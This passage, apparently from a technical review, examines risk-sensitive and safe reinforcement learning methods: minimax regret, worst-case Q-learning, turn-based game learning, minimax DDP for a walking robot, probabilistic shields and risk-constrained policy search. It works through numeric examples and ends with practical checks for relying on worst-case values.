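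Minimax regret doesn't make up for an uncertainty set that doesn't restrict the probabilities. If the set contains every distribution on the support, A's largest regret is 110, in a model where A is always fatal and B is always safe. B's largest regret is 200, in a model where B is always fatal and A is always safe. The agent correctly prefers A to B, but only because A's reward is higher. It would also choose an action with a reward of 10.01 and a hazard of one half over A. With δ = 0.05, the set still reflects the hazards, and A does better than B in every model, so A's regret relative to B is zero.

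Adding an action can also change the decision of an agent that minimizes its largest regret, even if the agent doesn't choose that action. If we add a sledge route worth 95 on ice and −100 on a dry floor, the largest regrets become 105 for the fast route, 104 for the slow one and 190 for the sledge, so the agent switches to the slow route. Adding the sledge wouldn't change a robust agent's choice between the fast and slow routes.

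Regret is also harder to compute because the agent needs to know the best achievable value in every model for comparison. Rigter proposes an approximation for sets of candidate MDPs and corrects a claim in an earlier version of the work that the method was exact under certain assumptions.

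## When are worst-case values still useful?

Risk measures and robust methods need probabilities or a set of plausible models, whereas worst-case values need only a list of possible outcomes. That list is enough to choose well when three conditions hold:

- Some policy avoids the bad outcome with certainty.
- Disturbances are bounded, so bad luck can do only limited damage.
- The model leaves out events that are too remote to plan for.

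Suppose a delivery robot has 20 minutes of battery, and a speed controller keeps each leg of its route between 3 and 5 minutes. A four-leg route takes at most 20 minutes, so the robot is certain to get back. A five-leg route takes 20 minutes on average if all times in that range are equally likely, so the battery runs out about half the time. The worst-case values correctly show that only the four-leg route is safe, and nobody has to measure how often a leg takes 5 minutes.

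Suppose a lift could trap the robot for an hour on any leg, with probability one in a million. Every route could then drain the battery, so all routes have the same worst-case value. The designer can break the tie by leaving the lift failure out of the model. The same method separates policies A and B, whose hazards have probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred. If the model omits hazards with probabilities below one in 100,000, A's worst-case value rises to 100 while B's stays at −100, and the agent chooses A.

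The omitted risks still add up. A has about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 steps, but about a 63% chance over a million. To keep the total omitted risk below 0.1% over 10,000 steps, a designer can omit hazards with a combined probability of at most one in ten million per step. A's hazard exceeds that limit, so it has to go back into the model, which restores the tie.

### When a single failure is unacceptable

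Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considers Q̂-learning useful when avoiding risk is imperative. This is reasonable because an agent that maximises an average will risk disaster for any gain, however small, if the probability of disaster is low enough. For example, it accepts a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion for a gain of 10 unless the penalty for the explosion exceeds about 10 million. An operator who would accept no gain in exchange for an explosion may not want to decide how large that penalty should be. The worst-case criterion finds a policy with no risk of explosion if one exists, and the penalty only has to make an explosion worse than every other outcome.

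The argument fails when every policy has some hazard, as is usual in physical systems, where motors, brakes and sensors can break. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that absolute safety is unattainable in many scenarios, and Geibel and Wysotzki make the same point about error states. An operator who can't eliminate risk presumably wants the policy with the lowest risk, and worst-case values don't show which one that is.

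In an extreme example that Law describes from Gaskett's cliff world, the greedy agent learned to jump off the cliff from the start square. In the worst case it would fall anyway, and jumping at once avoided the penalties for the steps before the fall. If the penalty is 1 for each step and 100 for a fall, with no discounting, jumping at once has a worst-case value of −100, while walking three steps and then falling has a value of −103. Gaskett concluded that the criterion was suitable only for adversarial games.

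### Games in which players take turns

In a game, the worst reply is a realistic prediction if the opponent is good. Littman's minimax-Q handles games in which both players move at once. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, study games in which only one player can act in each state, so neither player needs to randomise. Their update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r ± max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

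where α is the learning rate and each value is from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. The sign is plus if the same player moves again and minus if the turn passes to the opponent. Subtracting the opponent's best value has the same effect as taking the minimum over the opponent's replies. If the game also involves dice, the update averages over them.

In a game without dice, Heger's algorithm could learn the same values by playing against an opponent that moves at random, because every legal reply then has some chance of being played. Suppose a trap wins 10 against nine replies and loses 10 against the tenth. Against the random opponent, ordinary Q-learning would value the trap at 8, while Heger's algorithm would value it at −10, which is the most a good opponent would allow.

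Anderson and colleagues prove that their table becomes exact after finitely many updates if the game is deterministic and always ends, the learning rate is 1, all entries start at zero, and training keeps returning to every state and action. The values of final moves become correct first, then those of the moves before them.

Large games have too many states for an agent to explore them all. An agent playing alone can still estimate its return accurately if it stays in states it has explored. But an opponent can steer the game into unexplored states, where the agent may do much worse than it estimated. Anderson and colleagues therefore train the agent against a list of known opponents until it stops reaching new states and its value estimates stop changing. Its expected reward against any opponent on the list is then at least as high as estimated.

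The test used Atlatl, a strategy game in which red and blue teams fight on a hexagonal grid. The scenario had about a billion states, and the list contained 16 opponents that followed hand-written rules. Without special training against these opponents, the red team earned less than its table predicted against some of them, but the blue team did not. With the special training, learning stopped after about 500,000 games, and neither team earned less than predicted against any of the 16. At the reported 2.5 milliseconds per game, 500,000 games take about 21 minutes.

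The result shows that worst-case values can work without full exploration, but the guarantee doesn't cover opponents beyond the original sixteen. Until the agent meets an unseen reply, the table's values are too high, just as they are with an unseen catastrophe.

### Robots with limited disturbances

*Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (Morimoto and Atkeson, 2002) applied worst-case planning to a simulated walking robot. Differential dynamic programming (DDP) starts with one planned movement and repeatedly improves it, using a local approximation of how small changes affect the cost. It also produces corrections for when the robot strays from the plan. The minimax version adds an imaginary adversary that pushes on the joints. The controller minimises the cost while the adversary maximises it, but the adversary is penalised more for larger pushes.

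For a single push of size w, the adversary's penalty is Gw², where the designer chooses G. If a push adds 10w to the robot's cost, the adversary maximises 10w − Gw² by choosing w = 5/G. The push is 0.25 when G = 20 and 1 when G = 5, so a lower G makes the controller more cautious. Push size has no hard limit, but the penalty for a large enough push exceeds the adversary's gain. With neither a penalty nor a limit, the adversary could knock the robot over whatever the controller did.

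The robot had five links, was about 0.4 metres tall and weighed about 2 kilograms. Morimoto and Atkeson compared minimax DDP with standard DDP and a hand-tuned controller. They added joint friction that the controllers had no information about, first at a moderate level and then at three times that level. Control cost in the table is the average squared torque, in hundredths of a squared newton-metre.

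| Controller | Cost without added friction | Cost with moderate friction | Steps before falling with strong friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 7.50 | 8.97 | 49 |
| Standard DDP | 3.54 | 5.23 | 24 |
| Minimax DDP | 3.86 | 5.87 | over 1,000 |

Without the friction, minimax DDP used about 9% more control effort than standard DDP, a small increase in exchange for keeping the robot upright when the friction was present. Because the robot didn't fall, it could collect enough data to learn a model of the friction. Replanning with that model reduced the cost under strong friction from 17.1 to 11.3.

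The test suited the method well because friction is a steady force of limited size. The test doesn't show how the controller would handle a rare event such as a broken joint.

### Discarding actions before ranking the rest

Worst-case values can also serve as a filter. The agent discards actions whose worst case is below a limit, then chooses the remaining action with the highest expected value. The table adds a third action, "medium", to the earlier choice between "short" and "long". It gives a reward of 8 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1.

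| Action | Expected value | Worst-case value | Passes a limit of −10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | −20 | no |
| Medium | 6.7 | −5 | yes |
| Long | 4 | 4 | yes |

Ordinary Q-learning chooses "short" and Heger's algorithm chooses "long". The filter chooses "medium", which gives up only 0.3 on average to rule out the loss of 20.

This is the mixed objective of Coraluppi and Marcus applied to a single choice. In a longer task, a limit on total reward requires the agent to remember what it has earned, but a ban on catastrophe does not. The designer can run Heger's algorithm with a reward of −1 for catastrophe and 0 for everything else. In a finite problem, Q̂ settles at 0 for actions after which the agent can always avoid catastrophe, and below 0 for the others. The agent then learns ordinary Q values using only actions whose Q̂ is 0. It always has such an action available, because each one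 leads only to states that have at least one more.

In *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) study a related problem they call "beyond worst-case synthesis", which is to find a strategy that guarantees a minimum result in every case and does better on average under a given probability model. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) distinguishes this sure guarantee from an almost-sure one, which must hold with probability 1, and a probabilistic one, which must hold with at least a chosen probability.

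The distinction matters for the earlier robot that has to reach a charging point. It can guarantee arrival almost surely but not in every case, because an endless run of failed moves is possible, though with probability zero. An almost-sure guarantee doesn't help with policies A and B, because both have a positive probability of catastrophe on each step.

A filter that bans every action that could lead to catastrophe rejects both A and B, leaving the agent with no action to take. Some shields, which are programs that block unsafe actions before an agent takes them, avoid this problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) blocks actions that are too much riskier than the safest one available, so the safest action always remains available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows actions that keep risk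 below a limit over a fixed number of steps. If none qualifies, it allows actions whose risk is close to that of the safest. Both methods favour A, the less risky action, over B, but they need estimates of the hazards.

These shields judge each state separately, so small permitted risks can add up to more than the designer intended. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on overall risk and allow every policy that meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the left room meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. But a shield that allows both fatal actions also allows a policy that always ends in death. To enforce the limit, a shield has to block at least one of them, which rules out an acceptable policy.

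### Limiting the probability of catastrophe

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, which raises the weight on value until the risk reaches the limit ω, keeps risk and reward in separate tables. For each weight ξ, it looks for the policy with the highest

ξV − ρ

where V is the expected return and ρ is the probability of ever entering an error state. The search starts at ξ = 0, which gives the policy with the lowest risk and shows whether the limit is achievable.

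The earlier careful action pays 10 with a hazard of one in a million, and the reckless one pays 25 with a hazard of 0.1. Without a penalty for catastrophe, their average rewards are about 10 and 22.5. The algorithm prefers the careful action until ξ, the weight on reward, reaches about 0.1/12.5 = 0.008, then switches to the reckless one. If the hazard limit ω is 0.01, the reckless action exceeds it, so the agent keeps the careful action.

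The search can miss good policies. Suppose three actions have rewards of 0, 4 and 10 and risks of 0, 0.05 and 0.1. If the risk limit ω is 0.05, the second action is the best one allowed. But no value of ξ selects it, because the algorithm switches from the first action to the third when ξ reaches 0.01. Choosing the first or third action with equal probability would do even better, with an average reward of 5 and the same risk of 0.05. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that the best policies generally involve randomness, but they consider only deterministic ones to keep the algorithm efficient and its behaviour predictable.

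They first tested it on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges and two goals, one of them close to the error states. Each move went in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, the discount factor γ was 0.9, and the risk limit was 0.13.

| Policy | Average value | Non-error squares above the risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.442 | 0 of 25 |
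| Highest value | 0.460 | 2 of 25 |

The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that kept all 25 squares within the limit.

In a second test, the agent controlled the flow out of an industrial tank for 16 time steps. The inflow was random, and the agent had to keep the outflow close to a target without letting the tank get too full or too empty. The table gives the squared deviation from the target flow, so lower is better. The comparison method is an earlier mathematical optimisation approach by Li and colleagues.

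| Method | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Agent that sees the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Agent that fixes its actions in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The agent that saw the tank level did best, but it used information that the comparison method did not. The last row is the fairer comparison because that agent, like Li and colleagues' method, fixes its actions in advance. The result there is mixed. When Geibel and Wysotzki added limits on chemical concentrations, the lowest risk they could achieve was 0.062, so a designer who wanted a 5% limit would at least have learned that this controller couldn't meet it.

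The tank example also shows why risk needs its own table. The reward depended only on how close the chosen flow was to the target, so always choosing the target gave a perfect return, even if the tank overflowed. Mihatsch and Neuneier's risk-averse method chose this policy at every level of caution because the policy's return never varied. A worst-case learner given the same rewards would have chosen it too.

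### How current constrained methods differ

Limiting the expected total safety cost is one of the most popular formulations today, according to Wachi, Shen and Sui's *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Many methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training. These methods resemble Geibel and Wysotzki's, but the cost can be any quantity, such as time spent above a speed limit, and they use neural networks to handle much larger problems.

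An expected cost can differ from the probability of failure. If an agent enters an unsafe area in 1% of runs and stays there for 10 steps each time, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, ten times the probability of entering. A limit on this number is therefore stricter than the same limit on the probability. Discounting can have the opposite effect. With γ = 0.9, a failure after 44 steps adds only about 0.01 to the cost, so an agent can meet a low limit and still be likely to fail eventually.

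Wachi and colleagues also cover constraints that must hold with probability 1. These usually make policies safer but reduce their reward. They share a problem with Heger's criterion, because if every action risks a catastrophe and a single catastrophe violates the constraint, no policy is acceptable.

Many methods that limit total cost aim to meet the limit only after training. *ProSh* (2025) also enforces its limit during training, but the guarantee depends on how accurately the agent estimates the risk of a backup policy, and the theory focuses on deterministic environments.

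### Checks before relying on worst-case values

A practitioner can find most of these problems with three checks.

A table of worst-case values can't guide the choice in a state where every action has the same value, so it helps to count how many actions share the highest value in each state. If each estimate may be wrong by up to ε, differences below 2ε should count as ties. The agent should also have tried every action often, because a high starting value can make an untested action look better than the rest.

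Exact worst-case values don't change when a hazard becomes ten times less likely. They can change only if its probability falls to zero. If the lower probability should change the decision, the designer needs a criterion that uses probabilities. If the learned values do change, the agent has probably missed some rare events.

To check whether one rare sample sets a value, a designer can log the transitions, remove the one behind the lowest target and compute the values again. If an entry jumps from −100 to 4, the designer should find out whether the sample was a sensor fault. If it was real, the designer can also use the log to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. One catastrophe in 50,000 independent tries gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about one in 10,500, which can be compared with the risk that the task allows.
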